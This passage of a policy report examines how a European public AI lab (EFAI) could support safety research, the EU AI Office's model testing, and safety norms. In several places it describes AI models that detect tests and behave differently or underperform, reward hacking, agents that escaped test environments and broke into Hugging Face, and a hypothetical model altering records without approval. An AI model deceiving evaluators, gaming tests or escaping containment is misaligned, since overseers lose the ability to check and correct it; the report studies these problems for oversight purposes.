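If the laboratory reserved a tenth of the computing hours for safety research, which no founder has proposed, safety researchers would have about 1,140 chips all year. They could run about 70 copies of a model the size of EUROPA at once, at 16 chips each, and compare how they behave with and without the usual signs that they are being tested.

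The team could also train small models from scratch. By the usual rule of thumb, training a 7-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens of text takes 4.2 × 10^22 FLOP, or about 26 hours on 1,140 chips. In a year, the team could train about 340 such models, changing one part of the training each time to find out what makes a model behave differently in tests. Some faults may appear only in larger models, so the team would also need access to those.

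Libnanews points out that the value of the hours depends on which machines provide them and whether the laboratory can use enough chips together. An A100, the chip before the H100, is about a third as fast. Using many chips together matters less for much safety research than for frontier training. A very large model needs thousands of closely connected chips, but 340 small training runs can take place on different machines in different countries. Governments that can offer only scattered hours could therefore give them to safety researchers with little effect on the laboratory's largest projects.

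### Beyond chatbots, towards models of the physical world

The founders want the laboratory to work on models of the physical world, learning methods, simulation and tools that speed up scientific research. They aim to go beyond what today's large language models can do, according to Super Express' *Polska rusza do wyścigu o sztuczną inteligencję. Powstanie europejskie super laboratorium*.

Neither Libnanews nor Super Express lists safety, alignment, evaluation or trustworthiness as a research direction, and the Élysée promises "sovereign" AI in its headline. The Libnanews and Super Express articles are press summaries, so the omission is only weak evidence about the eventual mandate. The laboratory's management will set the first programmes and could include safety.

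The research on physical models could contribute to safety even if it isn't labelled as safety research. A "world model" predicts how a scene will change after an action. Before a kitchen robot lifts a pan of hot oil, it could use a world model to compare several movements and choose the one with the best predicted result. A separate program could check each prediction against a rule, such as keeping the oil away from people, and block any movement predicted to break it. ARIA's work on safe-by-design systems relies on world models for this kind of check.

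World models also create a new kind of failure. A robot that searches thousands of plans for the best predicted result will tend to pick plans whose results its model overestimates. This resembles reward hacking, except that the robot exploits errors in its own predictions. The laboratory would have to reduce these errors anyway to make its systems useful.

### A probable forerunner that promised reliability

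France, Germany and the Commission had earlier announced a European Frontier AI Initiative, also a public-private non-profit, planned for launch in early 2026. It was probably the forerunner of EFAI, given the similar name and structure, though neither Libnanews nor Super Express links the two.

The earlier announcement promised models that would be "more reliable" and "more aligned with our values", according to *Frontier AI initiative*, a commentary by the Centre for Future Generations. By February 2026 the plans had become more specific. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* that an internal document listed reinforcement learning, agentic AI, physical AI and world models among the possible "research bets".

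None of these is a safety field, but reinforcement learning and AI agents raise problems that safety researchers study. Reward hacking arises in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successes, and the systems that broke into Hugging Face were AI agents. A laboratory that works on both would have useful examples to study in alignment research and a strong reason to test its own systems carefully.

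The Centre for Future Generations urged the founders to base the mission on interpretability, robustness and human agency. It also wanted the laboratory to do security-sensitive research in-house. In its view, a non-profit is freer to do such work because it does not face the commercial pressure to "release or perish".

That argument is only partly convincing for EFAI, whose founders also hope it will produce new companies. Boursorama describes the seven-state project simply as a way to foster a new generation of European start-ups, while Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* presents it as a way to reduce reliance on American and Chinese providers. Both aims put pressure on the lab to produce results quickly.

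### Decisions still open

The organisers plan to start operations and announce more contributors in the second quarter of 2027. By then or soon afterwards, they must settle at least five matters that could include a safety mandate.

| Decision | Who is involved | What a safety mandate could add |
|---|---|---|
| Statutes of the consortium and the company | The participating states; the Commission has to approve the consortium | Safety research as a stated purpose, safety duties for large models even if the lab never releases them, and an official who can stop a project |
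| Choice of director | The advisory committee contributes | Experience of managing safety research, or a safety deputy with direct access to the consortium |
| First programmes | The laboratory's management, with advice from the committee | At least one programme on alignment, interpretability or evaluation, with its own staff |
| Rules for allocating computing time | The committee contributes; the laboratory then divides the hours | A fixed share for safety research, and a test plan for every very large project |
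| Publication licences | The founders have not said | Openness by default, with an exception for models that fail defined tests |

The statutes are the best place for the basic duties, because a later director could not easily drop them. Details such as test scores will soon be out of date, so instead of including them, the statutes could require the laboratory to adopt a safety framework before its first large training run and require the consortium's approval for any change that weakens it.

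A government that wants the laboratory to open quickly could fairly object that negotiating a long safety code would delay it, but a stated purpose and a power to stop projects would take only a few lines. If even those proved too controversial, a temporary version could be put in the rules for allocating computing time, which the laboratory needs before it can give anyone access.

Licences raise the dispute over open weights again, but the plan for start-ups adds a separate problem, because a model could be transferred without its safety test results. Suppose the laboratory finds that its model for controlling factory robots sometimes ignores a stop command. It repairs the fault as well as it can, then transfers the model to a start-up founded by two of its researchers. As the seller, the start-up would have to meet the legal duties for the product, but its engineers might not know about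 the failed test, and customers almost certainly wouldn't. A licence could require the laboratory to hand over its full test record with the model.

### Outside evaluators for the governments' own lab

The day before the launch, EU ministers in Brussels called for closer international cooperation and a global agreement on AI safety, according to UA.News' *Ministrowie UE wezwali do globalnego porozumienia w sprawie bezpieczeństwa AI*, which cites Politico. Hungary had already proposed involving outside evaluators in laboratories that develop advanced models. Hungary isn't one of EFAI's seven founding governments, but they could apply its proposal to their own laboratory without waiting for a global agreement.

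Ministers from the founding countries had different priorities in Brussels. Anne Le Hénanff of France said that Europe should play an important role in shaping the framework for AI safety. Karsten Wildberger of Germany stressed that Europe had to catch up with the leading developers, and Dariusz Standerski of Poland asked for more investment and automated responses to cyber threats. At the launch of EFAI, Standerski said that the next breakthroughs in AI should be made in Europe as well as used there. None of these positions conflicts with putting evaluators in the laboratory, but only Le Hénanff's points clearly towards it.

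### Who sits on the advisory committee

The science and innovation committee has unusual influence for an advisory body because it will help choose the director, the first research directions and the rules for public computing time. Its researchers and entrepreneurs serve in a personal capacity. Libnanews and Super Express together name four members, two of whom have worked on questions close to safety.

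Menna El-Assady, a computer scientist at ETH Zurich, builds interactive tools that help people understand and correct machine learning models. In 2023 she and colleagues presented RLHF-Blender, software for studying how different kinds of human feedback affect what a model learns. This work is relevant to alignment because developers use such feedback to train models to behave as intended.

Bernhard Schölkopf, a director in the Max Planck network, is best known for research on causality in machine learning. A model that has mostly seen cows on grass may fail to recognise one on a beach because it has learned to rely on the background. Schölkopf and others, including Yoshua Bengio, have argued that models should learn causal relationships, which are more likely to hold when conditions change. This could make models more reliable outside the laboratory, though it would not necessarily reveal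 a model that deliberately behaves well only in tests. He has also contributed to interpretability research on how language models choose between a fact they have learned and a conflicting statement in their input.

The other two have different specialities. Marylou Gabrié, a physicist at the École normale supérieure, uses machine learning to simulate physical systems, which fits EFAI's scientific aims. Piotr Sankowski, who directs Poland's IDEAS Research Institute, is mainly an expert on algorithms. In November he joined an appeal to EU leaders for more investment in AI, according to Interia Biznes' *Liderzy nauki, biznesu i technologii biją na alarm ws. AI*.

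El-Assady and Schölkopf could judge the quality of a proposed interpretability programme. None of the four is known mainly for work on alignment or on testing models for dangerous capabilities, so the committee would benefit from a member who is.

### The five tests, provisionally

These results are based on how Libnanews and Super Express describe the launch. The statutes, the first programmes or the allocation rules could change any of them.

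- Agenda: not shown. World models could support safety research, but the founders have named no problems in alignment, interpretability or evaluation.
- Resources: not shown. The founders have announced no money, posts or computing time for safety alone, and the governments have yet to commit the 100 million GPU-hours.
- Duties: not shown. The founders have announced no rule on testing, training or releasing models. The AI factories' eligibility rule would apply if some of the computing time came from the EU's share.
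- Oversight: not shown. The consortium could become an effective outside check, since it would own the laboratory and supply much of its computing power, but it has no announced power over individual projects.
- Sharing: not shown. The founders want open science, which would probably make many results public, but they have not chosen licences or announced a duty to report failed tests and incidents.

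## The AI Office's safety testing, and a public lab as its technical arm

RAISE, EUROPA and EFAI have yet to show a programme that tests models for dangerous capabilities. The European Commission is building one in its AI Office, with paid help from outside specialists. A public lab could supply some of the expertise the office lacks. But anyone who tests a model on the Commission's behalf must be independent of every AI provider, so the staff of a lab that released its own models would probably not qualify.

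### Forty people and a panel of sixty

The AI Office has more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds, according to a parliamentary reply by Henna Virkkunen quoted in Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Press reports in July 2026 gave slightly lower counts for the unit, with 36 in Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) and 37 in tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reports that the Commission was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies, but this may refer to the existing team, since the number is so close to the unit's size.

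The unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025, so Lucilla Sioli, who runs the AI Office, covered the post. In January 2026 the Commission appointed Matthieu Delescluse, a long-serving official with a doctorate in neuroscience but no direct experience in AI safety, according to tportal. The unit has attracted some strong researchers. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* names Jan Brauner, who came from Oxford and RAND, as the unit's first staff member.

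Whether forty people are enough depends partly on how rare the faults are. Suppose the benefits agency's model changes a record without approval in one task out of 1,000. An evaluator who wants a 95% chance of seeing this at least once has to run n tasks, where:

0.999^n = 0.05, so n ≈ 3,000

If a specialist needs half an hour to check each run, checking them all takes 1,500 hours, nearly a working year, for one fault in one model. Software can do most of the checking, but someone first has to show that it detects the fault.

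The office can also consult a scientific panel established by Article 68 of the AI Act. The Commission appointed the panel's 60 independent experts on 1 June 2026 for two years. They can request information and formally alert the office to a possible systemic risk, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. Members serve in a personal capacity, so they are advisers and not a second testing team. They first met in person on 23 November and were still deciding the scope of their initial work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, weapons and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

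In 2025 Maria Eriksson and colleagues at the Joint Research Centre reviewed about 100 studies of the shortcomings of AI benchmarks. They found problems such as test questions leaking into training data, developers gaming their scores, and tests that did not measure what they were meant to. The centre's planned hub for evaluating scientific models could build on this work.

### What the €9 million buys

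The Commission has also hired contractors. Its tender for technical assistance on AI safety is worth €9,080,000 and is divided into six lots, according to Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. A LessWrong post, *Your AI safety org could get EU funding*, gives the budgets for four of the lots, which leaves about €2.3 million for the other two.

| Lot | Budget |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks | €1.8 million |
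| Cyber offence | €2 million |
| Loss of control, including deceptive or overly autonomous models | €1.8 million |
| Harmful manipulation | €1.2 million |
| Sociotechnical risks | About €2.3 million together with the next lot |
| Software for testing AI agents | See above |

For each risk, contractors hold workshops with the AI Office to work out how the harm might happen and at what threshold a model becomes a concern, and then develop tests. The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* tender notice specifies that the new evaluation tools will be private to the Commission, which is sensible because developers cannot train a model to pass a test they have not seen.

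FAR.AI, an American non-profit that does AI safety research, leads the consortium that won the CBRN lot. It will provide threat models, benchmarks and assessments of frontier models, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*. Its partners include GovAI, SaferAI and SecureBio. SecureBio (2026) announced in February that it would write the biological tests. It had already won a similar contract from the American government.

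These announcements from FAR.AI and SecureBio describe planned work, not results. Some of the tests may never become public, so outsiders will find it hard to judge what the money has bought. At the €100,000 per researcher a year assumed earlier, the whole tender would pay for about 90 person-years of work across six subjects.

### The powers in force since August

Since 2 August 2026 the office has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models in three main steps:

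1. Under Article 91, it can request documents and other information from a provider.
2. Under Article 92, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access through a programming interface or by other technical means, including access to source code.
3. Under Article 93, the Commission can require the provider to comply with its duties or reduce a risk. It can also require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

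The office must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, before it evaluates a model. It can evaluate a model only to assess compliance when the provider's information was not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk, for example after an alert from the scientific panel.

The AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to the 24th, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the 29th. Mätzler's date is probably the better one because his firm represents providers. Some requests concerned security, outside evaluations and monitoring of models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data.

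On 6 November the office sent OpenAI and Anthropic specific questions, some of them contributed by the scientific panel, about models that had escaped from their test environments. Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies were sometimes unaware of what their own agents were doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

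Enforcement is at an early stage. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* reports that the Commission had found no breach and imposed no sanction by mid-October. In November, Virkkunen was still describing investigations as a possibility. Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) reports that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier had mentioned recalls in September as a measure for "extreme cases".

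The office's power over research models is also disputed. Hardwareluxx reports that experts generally think the research exemption covers incidents like the Hugging Face break-in, but a Commission official argues that the Act can apply if a model breaks out and affects the EU market.

Even when the office gets access, it needs its own methods. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) argues for deeper access partly because an evaluator who can only send a model questions may miss a fault that shows up in its internal computations. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, adds that providers still largely decide what "safe" means, which evaluations count as conclusive and when to stop testing. The Commission is building secure test environments so that it can examine advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). A public lab could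 help with this in at least three legal roles.

### As an appointed evaluator under Article 92

Article 92 looks like the obvious basis for a partnership. If the office suspected that a company's model behaved differently when tested, it could appoint interpretability researchers from a public lab to examine the model and report back. The office would then decide what to do.

Experts appointed under Article 92 must meet the same criteria as members of the scientific panel, including independence from any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. Panel members may not work for a provider or have a contract with one during their term, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*. A public lab that puts its own model on the market becomes a provider, which would make its employees ineligible for appointment.

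This would rule out Domyn's staff, and probably also the Fraunhofer researchers behind Teuken-7B. EFAI's employees could qualify only while EFAI kept its models for research, but its founders want open science and new start-ups. Eligibility in the RAISE network would depend on what each institute had released.

The ban on contracts is harder to interpret. Taken literally, it would exclude anyone with a paid chatbot subscription, which can't be the intention. But a research institute that receives free models or computing time from Google DeepMind or Mistral through RAISE has a more serious tie to a provider, and the Commission would have to decide whether that tie disqualified the institute's staff.

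Under this rule, the public lab best qualified to examine other developers' models would be one that trained models only for research and released none. The AI Act supervises this kind of lab least, so founders who wanted this role for their lab would need to write safety duties into its statutes.

Under Article 92, the Commission also appoints experts for particular evaluations rather than to permanent posts. It has to set out the selection procedure in an implementing act. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI providers see EU network of model evaluators peer-review external evaluations* that peer reviews of existing evaluations would inform that act. A lab could not hire thirty evaluators on the chance of an occasional appointment, so it would need regular funding from elsewhere.

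### As a testing support structure under Article 84

Article 84 provides a more permanent arrangement by requiring the Commission to designate one or more "Union AI testing support structures". Their tasks come from the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance, the system by which authorities check products such as toys and electrical equipment. A structure would test products at authorities' request, give independent technical advice, and develop new methods of analysis. The Commission and the AI Board could also request its advice.

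Suppose a national authority hears that the benefits agency's model is changing records without approval. From December 2027, when the main rules for high-risk systems apply, the authority could ask the structure to investigate with a test that few national authorities could run alone. The structure's engineers would build a copy of the agency's software with invented claimants, a realistic queue and none of the usual signs of a test. They would then run several thousand claims through it and log every change the model made to a record.

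Article 84 suits finished systems better than the models inside them, because market surveillance covers products. The distinction matters less now that the AI Office supervises both a model and most systems its developer builds on it. For example, the office could ask a testing structure to examine a company's chatbot and advise on the underlying model.

Article 84 does not give a testing structure its own right to see a company's weights or source code, so the AI Office or a national authority would have to obtain them. It also provides no budget, although under the 2019 regulation authorities are expected to pay for tests and the EU may contribute.

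It is unclear whether a public AI lab could be designated. Under the 2019 regulation, a testing facility must be accredited, serve only public authorities, and either be a public body of a member state or belong to the Commission. Article 84 adopts the regulation's list of tasks but does not expressly adopt these conditions. If they apply anyway, a lab that helps start-ups would be ineligible, and EFAI, a company owned by a consortium of states, might not count as a public body of a member state. A testing institute that serves only public authorities would be the safer choice.

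### As a supplier of methods and trained staff

The lab could also supply test methods and leave the testing to others. The Commission can already buy such methods by tender, fund them through research grants or learn about them from published work. According to the European Commission, the AI Office also has a Network of Evaluators, in which research institutes, companies and public bodies refine methods for testing general-purpose models. A public lab could probably join it without a change in the law.

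A lab could contribute most by studying models it had deliberately trained to misbehave. Its researchers could train 20 small models, ten of which act differently when they recognise a test, and give them all to the AI Office's contractors without saying which ten those are. The contractors' method would pass this trial if they identified all ten, but if they found only six, the office would know not to rely on it for a company's model. The AI Office would struggle to do this itself because it lacks comparable computing power.

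EFAI could afford such work. At €2 per GPU-hour, a tenth of the 100 million GPU-hours its governments are considering would be worth about €20 million a year, more than twice the value of the whole safety tender.

Trained people may be even more useful than methods. A researcher could spend three years on interpretability at the lab and then two at the AI Office, which would help with the office's hiring problem. Moving from the office to the lab would be more awkward, since an official who had seen OpenAI's confidential test results could take that knowledge to a competitor. The office is already considering cooling-off periods for embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with "employee-like access" for an extended time. The European Commission's *Call for participants* lists this among the questions about embedded evaluators for a workshop planned for January 2027. The lab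 and the office could agree on a similar waiting period for officials who move to the lab.

Nothing would oblige the lab to supply any of this, and managers under pressure to build a world model could let the evaluation work lapse. The Commission might also refuse to buy from the lab, because EU procurement rules let it reject a bidder whose other interests could affect the work. This conflict is clearest with private tests. A lab that writes a secret test for dangerous cyber skills must keep it from its own model developers, who could otherwise train their models on it.

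### Can the Commission fund, supervise and examine at once?

The Commission's AI Office already has one unit that funds research and development in AI and robotics and another that oversees the establishment of AI factories, according to EUbusiness. The safety unit is in the same office and has the same director. If a Commission-funded lab also tested models for the safety unit, the Commission would fund and supervise a developer while using it to test that developer's competitors.

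Suppose EFAI is about to release a model for factory robots, and its evaluators report that an American company's rival model fails a loss-of-control test. The Commission restricts the American model, and EFAI wins its customers. Even if the evaluators were right, the company would go to court, and the American government, already irritated by EU fines on technology companies, would probably call the test protectionism. The warning might then have less effect than if it had come from an evaluator with no competing product.

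The opposite case, in which EFAI's own model failed the test, may be more dangerous. EFAI's staff would have to report a failure that embarrassed their employer, and the AI Office would have to act against a project its colleagues had promoted. Leniency towards a public lab would also be harder to notice, because no competitor would have seen the results.

Access is a further problem, because a model's weights are among a company's most valuable secrets. OpenAI could reasonably object to giving them to a rival's employees, even if those employees promised not to use what they learned.

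The Commission can find expert evaluators that don't compete with the companies whose models they test. It has hired two, FAR.AI and SecureBio, to assess frontier models. The best argument for accepting the lab's conflict of interest is that people who have trained large models know where to look for faults, so a regulator that refused to consult developers would lose a lot of expertise. That is a reason for close contact between the lab and the evaluators, but not for having the lab do the testing.

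Lab founders could reduce the conflict in several ways:

| Separation | What it would help with | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| A distinct legal entity for testing, with its own director, staff and budget | Keeps competitors' secrets away from the lab's developers and may make the evaluators eligible under Article 92 | The same governments could own both bodies, and a minister who wanted the lab to succeed could put pressure on either |
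| Outside evaluators for the lab's own models | The lab no longer judges its own work | The evaluators might depend on the Commission for other contracts, and few organisations have the skills |
| Published methods and results | Other researchers can repeat a test and look for bias | Publishing a biological test could help an attacker, and developers could train models to pass a published one |

A distinct legal entity is the most important of these, but it would also need to be independent in practice. If it rented all its computing time from the lab, for example, the lab could delay an unwelcome test by saying the chips were busy. A guaranteed share of EuroHPC's capacity would avoid this.

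Secrecy is a manageable problem. The evaluators could set the pass mark before testing, apply the same mark to the lab's model and its competitors' models, and give the full results in confidence to a few members of the scientific panel. They would publish only the pass marks and a summary. This would not satisfy everyone, but it would make favouritism much harder to hide.

The AI Office's current work on independence covers only part of the conflict. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, the office is developing a system for scoring the outside evaluators that companies use, and wants them free from the provider's "managerial, financial or operational influence". This guards well against evaluators who are lenient towards the company that pays them, but a competitor such as EFAI might get a perfect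 score for evaluating OpenAI, which has no influence over it. If the office ever used a public lab, it would need to count ties to competitors as well.

None of these arrangements would separate the office's funding units from its safety unit. The United States faced a similar problem with its Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted nuclear power and regulated it until Congress split the agency in 1974. The EU could likewise move AI funding to another department or make the safety unit an independent agency. Either change would take much longer than writing a lab's statutes, so the founders should not rely on it.

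### The missing link in the proposals

None of the proposals examined so far would make a public lab the AI Office's evaluator. CLAIRE and euRobotics published their moonshot proposal before the office existed. Renda's proposal includes a link to the office, but not for testing. The Centre for Future Generations came closest with its risk unit, RAID, but wanted it to stay independent of regulators. The organisers of the Frontier AI Grand Challenge did not announce any requirement for the winner to help the office.

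The Joint Research Centre's planned hub, in which the AI Office is to take part, comes closest to linking the office's safety testing with a public lab. The hub would belong to the Commission, so it would avoid the problem of a lab testing its competitors, as long as it released no models of its own. RAISE's researchers could supply the hub with methods, though the "Science for AI" call does not require them to.

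EFAI's founders have not settled the laboratory's statutes, so they can still choose its role in safety testing. If they want it to release models and create companies, they should plan for it to supply methods and trained people, and leave the testing of competitors to a separate institute. Its staff could test other developers' models under Article 92 only if the laboratory gave up releasing its own.

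## Whether a public lab could set safety norms for other developers

A public lab could change how other developers work without testing their models. It could develop test methods that companies are then legally required to use, or that technical committees write into standards. It could give away software that evaluators adopt. It could also build a competitive model under stricter rules than its rivals follow, which would show that a developer can follow those rules and still compete. Only this last approach requires the lab to train frontier models, and a European lab is less likely to succeed at it than at the others.

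Suppose the lab's interpretability researchers discover a pattern of internal activity that appears when a model recognises a test. Checking for this pattern would have exposed the model at the benefits agency, but the method will have no effect elsewhere until other developers have a reason to use it.

### Law: a duty that rises with the research

The Code of Practice may give a public lab a way to set safety norms for other developers. In the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories recognise that appropriate measures "will often require Signatories to adopt at least the state of the art", which the glossary defines as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". Best practice is whatever the providers of the most capable models accept as best, but a public lab can advance the state of the art without their agreement.

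The duty is firmer for testing. Before release, signatories have to carry out "at least state-of-the-art model evaluations", with techniques that minimise the risk of the model deceiving its evaluators. The glossary's definition of deception includes a model that detects an evaluation and underperforms, which is close to what the lab's method would reveal. The method could reach a company like this:

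1. The lab publishes the method, with code and evidence that it works on several models.
2. Other researchers reproduce the results, and evaluators start using it.
3. A signatory prepares a new model. If it relies on an older test, it must be able to justify the choice to the AI Office on request.
4. The AI Office asks for the justification and, if it is weak, presses the company to test again.

This does not require amending the Code. The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the safety chapter recommended a review about every two years, and the wording allows expectations to rise between reviews.

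The weak point is that no institution declares what the state of the art is. A company could argue that a method that works on a 7-billion-parameter model is unproven on its own much larger one, and it might be right. Someone at the AI Office also has to notice the new method, but the chairs warned in July 2025 that following frontier research was "nobody's job" there, and asked for a foresight unit to do it.

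The lab could also influence which risks companies examine. When signatories list the risks of a model, they have to consider information from the AI Office, its scientific panel and any other initiative that the office endorses for this purpose. The European Commission gives the International Network of AI Safety Institutes as an example. If the office also endorsed a public lab, signatories would have to consider the lab's warnings, such as a warning that models had begun to recognise tests.

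These duties bind few companies directly. The chairs assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would have to meet them, and Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the Code. But others already use the wording to assess developers. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares it with what eight developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud in China, report about their tests. (Elicitation means trying to bring out everything a model can do, for example by giving it tools or several attempts.) CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested in 2025 that the chapter may indicate the norms that will "shape global expectations for frontier AI governance". A bad score on an indicator has no legal effect, but it can embarrass a company that says it takes safety seriously.

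### Standards: more legal weight, much less speed

A harmonised standard is a technical specification that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A company that follows one gets a "presumption of conformity", so an authority that thinks its product breaks the law has to prove it. Following the Code does not give a company this presumption. Two of the standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, created a joint committee for AI, JTC 21, in June 2021, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

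JTC 21 isn't currently writing standards for general-purpose models. Sebastian Hallensleben (2025), who chaired the committee at the time, explained that its standards cover high-risk systems, which come late in the chain from model to product, while the Code covers the models at the start. The Commission could also request standards for models under the provision reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 40*. Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* describes the Code as a bridge until such standards exist. But the Commission has chosen to test the Code first, according to MLex's *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air*.

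The lab's method could still be useful in a standard for high-risk systems. The benefits agency's system would probably be high-risk, because the AI Act puts systems that assess people's eligibility for public benefits in that category. The Commission has asked for standards on robustness and human oversight.

To get the method into one of these standards, the lab's researchers would join JTC 21 through a national standards body. They would have to persuade the other experts and then the national bodies of about 25 countries, which make the decisions. The Commission would review the standard after a public enquiry and publication, and the presumption of conformity would begin only once the standard was listed in the Official Journal.

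Setting standards takes years. The committee was five years old when CEN and CENELEC adopted a standard on quality management on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* (2026). Other drafts were so late that a small group of experts had to take over six of them, with the end of 2026 as the target, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that, to protect that schedule, the technical board stopped registering proposals outside the Commission's request until the committee had dealt with comments from the public enquiry, so a lab with a new proposal in autumn 2025 would have had to wait.

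Some delay is reasonable, because a committee should adopt only methods that have been shown to work. A greater danger is that a standard fixes one test and developers train their models to pass it. JTC 21 could avoid this by standardising how test methods are checked instead of the methods themselves. For example, evaluators could use any method that passed the same blind trial used for the AI Office's contractors, run on models that a public lab has deliberately made faulty.

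A lab with permanent funding could also afford to send people to standards meetings for years. StandICT, the EU's fellowship programme for standards experts, has given over €7 million to more than 900 people, or roughly €7,800 each, which pays for a few weeks of work. The European Ombudsman has questioned the Commission about JTC 21's transparency because the committee shares its minutes and list of participants only with its members.

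### Tools: what the UK institute has achieved with Inspect

The UK's AI Security Institute is the closest existing equivalent to a public lab that sets norms. It is a government body that tests advanced models but does not build frontier models. In May 2024 it released Inspect, free software for running evaluations.

An evaluator could use Inspect to run the earlier simulation of the benefits agency and automatically score whether the model waited for approval. Another team could then repeat the test on a different model and compare the results. A companion collection has more than 200 ready-made evaluations, including most of the benchmarks that frontier developers commonly report. The AI Security Institute describes the collection as a first step towards shared standards of measurement.

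Inspect has spread without any law requiring its use. In the AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*, Apollo Research says it dropped its own evaluation software after a three-month trial because Inspect had features that "would take us months to build ourselves". METR calls Inspect "absolutely central" to its evaluations. Other governments also use it, more than 240 people have contributed code, and the OECD lists it in its catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI (OECD's *Inspect*).

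The institute chose these testimonials itself, and the organisations it names are evaluators, not model developers. Still, when Inspect came out, the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, hoped only that it would become "a building block" for safety institutes, research organisations and academia, according to the UK government's *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform*. It has clearly become one. A public lab could add its own method to Inspect as a module, and many evaluators could use it within days. That seems a much better plan than writing a European rival.

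A shared set of tests makes results comparable but doesn't set a pass mark, so a company can run every test, score badly and still release the model.

### Does a norm-setter need its own frontier model?

The UK institute also gets access to companies' models before release. In late 2024, for example, it and its American counterpart published joint pre-release tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The companies agreed to this voluntarily. The chairs of the Code's safety chapter note that the institute has recruited experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind even though it has no regulation to enforce. They attribute this to higher pay, quick hiring and a team of headhunters who travelled to California.

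Its third activity is funding. The Alignment Project, which began in July 2025, received over 800 applications from 466 institutions and funded 60 projects, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. One grant went to LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio. LawZero is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another, trained to have as little agency as possible, checks them. Another grant went to Stanford physicists who want to make it easier to predict what a training run will produce.

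The project has £27 million (about €31 million), nearly twice the budget of RAISE's "Science for AI" network. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, and Anthropic and Microsoft are also among the funders. So companies are paying for alignment research that a government institute helps choose, and the institute can have this influence without training models itself. Some of the results may become the state of the art that the Code refers to.

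| Mechanism | Evidence from the UK institute | Does the lab need its own frontier model? |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Britain has no equivalent of the Code, but British methods can count as state of the art in the EU | No |
| Standards | Little so far, though Inspect gives committees widely used software to draw on | No |
| Tools | Strong: independent evaluators and other governments have adopted Inspect | No, but it needs enough computing power to test the largest open models |
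| Example | None, since it has no model of its own to release under stricter rules | Yes, for a convincing demonstration |

The British institute has had a clearer effect on how AI models are tested than on how companies behave. Evaluators use its software, but it is hard to tell whether its findings have ever led a company to delay a release. The institute also relies on companies to share their models voluntarily, and a company that disliked its results could stop. The AI Office has legal powers that the institute lacks, including the power to appoint outside experts, so the same expertise might achieve more in the EU.

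### Example: proving that strict rules are affordable

Companies often say that stricter safety rules would cost too much or slow them down. A public lab could test this. It could remove dangerous biology from its training data, give outsiders two months to examine each model and stop training whenever a model failed a test. If its models matched the best commercial ones and cost 5% more, the companies' objection would be weaker. Such a result could count as an advance under the Code, whose signatories recognise that a provider advances the state of the art by achieving equal or better safety more efficiently.

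There may also be a market for such a model, though customers would pay only for the kinds of reliability they can see. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* proposes that mid-sized economies build frontier models together. It argues that high-value industries want control over their AI tools and confidence in their reliability, and that countries with strong data protection and courts are well placed to provide both. The Paris Peace Forum (2025), which published the same blueprint, considers competitive models feasible if these countries pool their computing power, talent and data.

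According to Chatham House, CERN's example inspired the design of organisations in molecular biology and astronomy. But those were scientific bodies with no competitors to worry about. An AI company that copied a two-month waiting period would give its rivals two extra months to catch up or pull ahead.

The demonstration also fails if the public model is mediocre. If it trailed the leading models by a year, their developers could blame the rules, and outsiders couldn't easily tell whether the rules or a shortage of chips had caused the gap. For a fairer comparison, the lab could train two 7-billion-parameter models, one on filtered data and one on the same data unfiltered, and measure how much the filter reduced performance. Each would take about a day to train on the 1,140 chips from the EFAI example. This would give companies measurements without requiring a frontier model, although the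 effects of delay and commercial pressure would appear only when developers were actually competing.

### What kind of CERN for AI would have influence?

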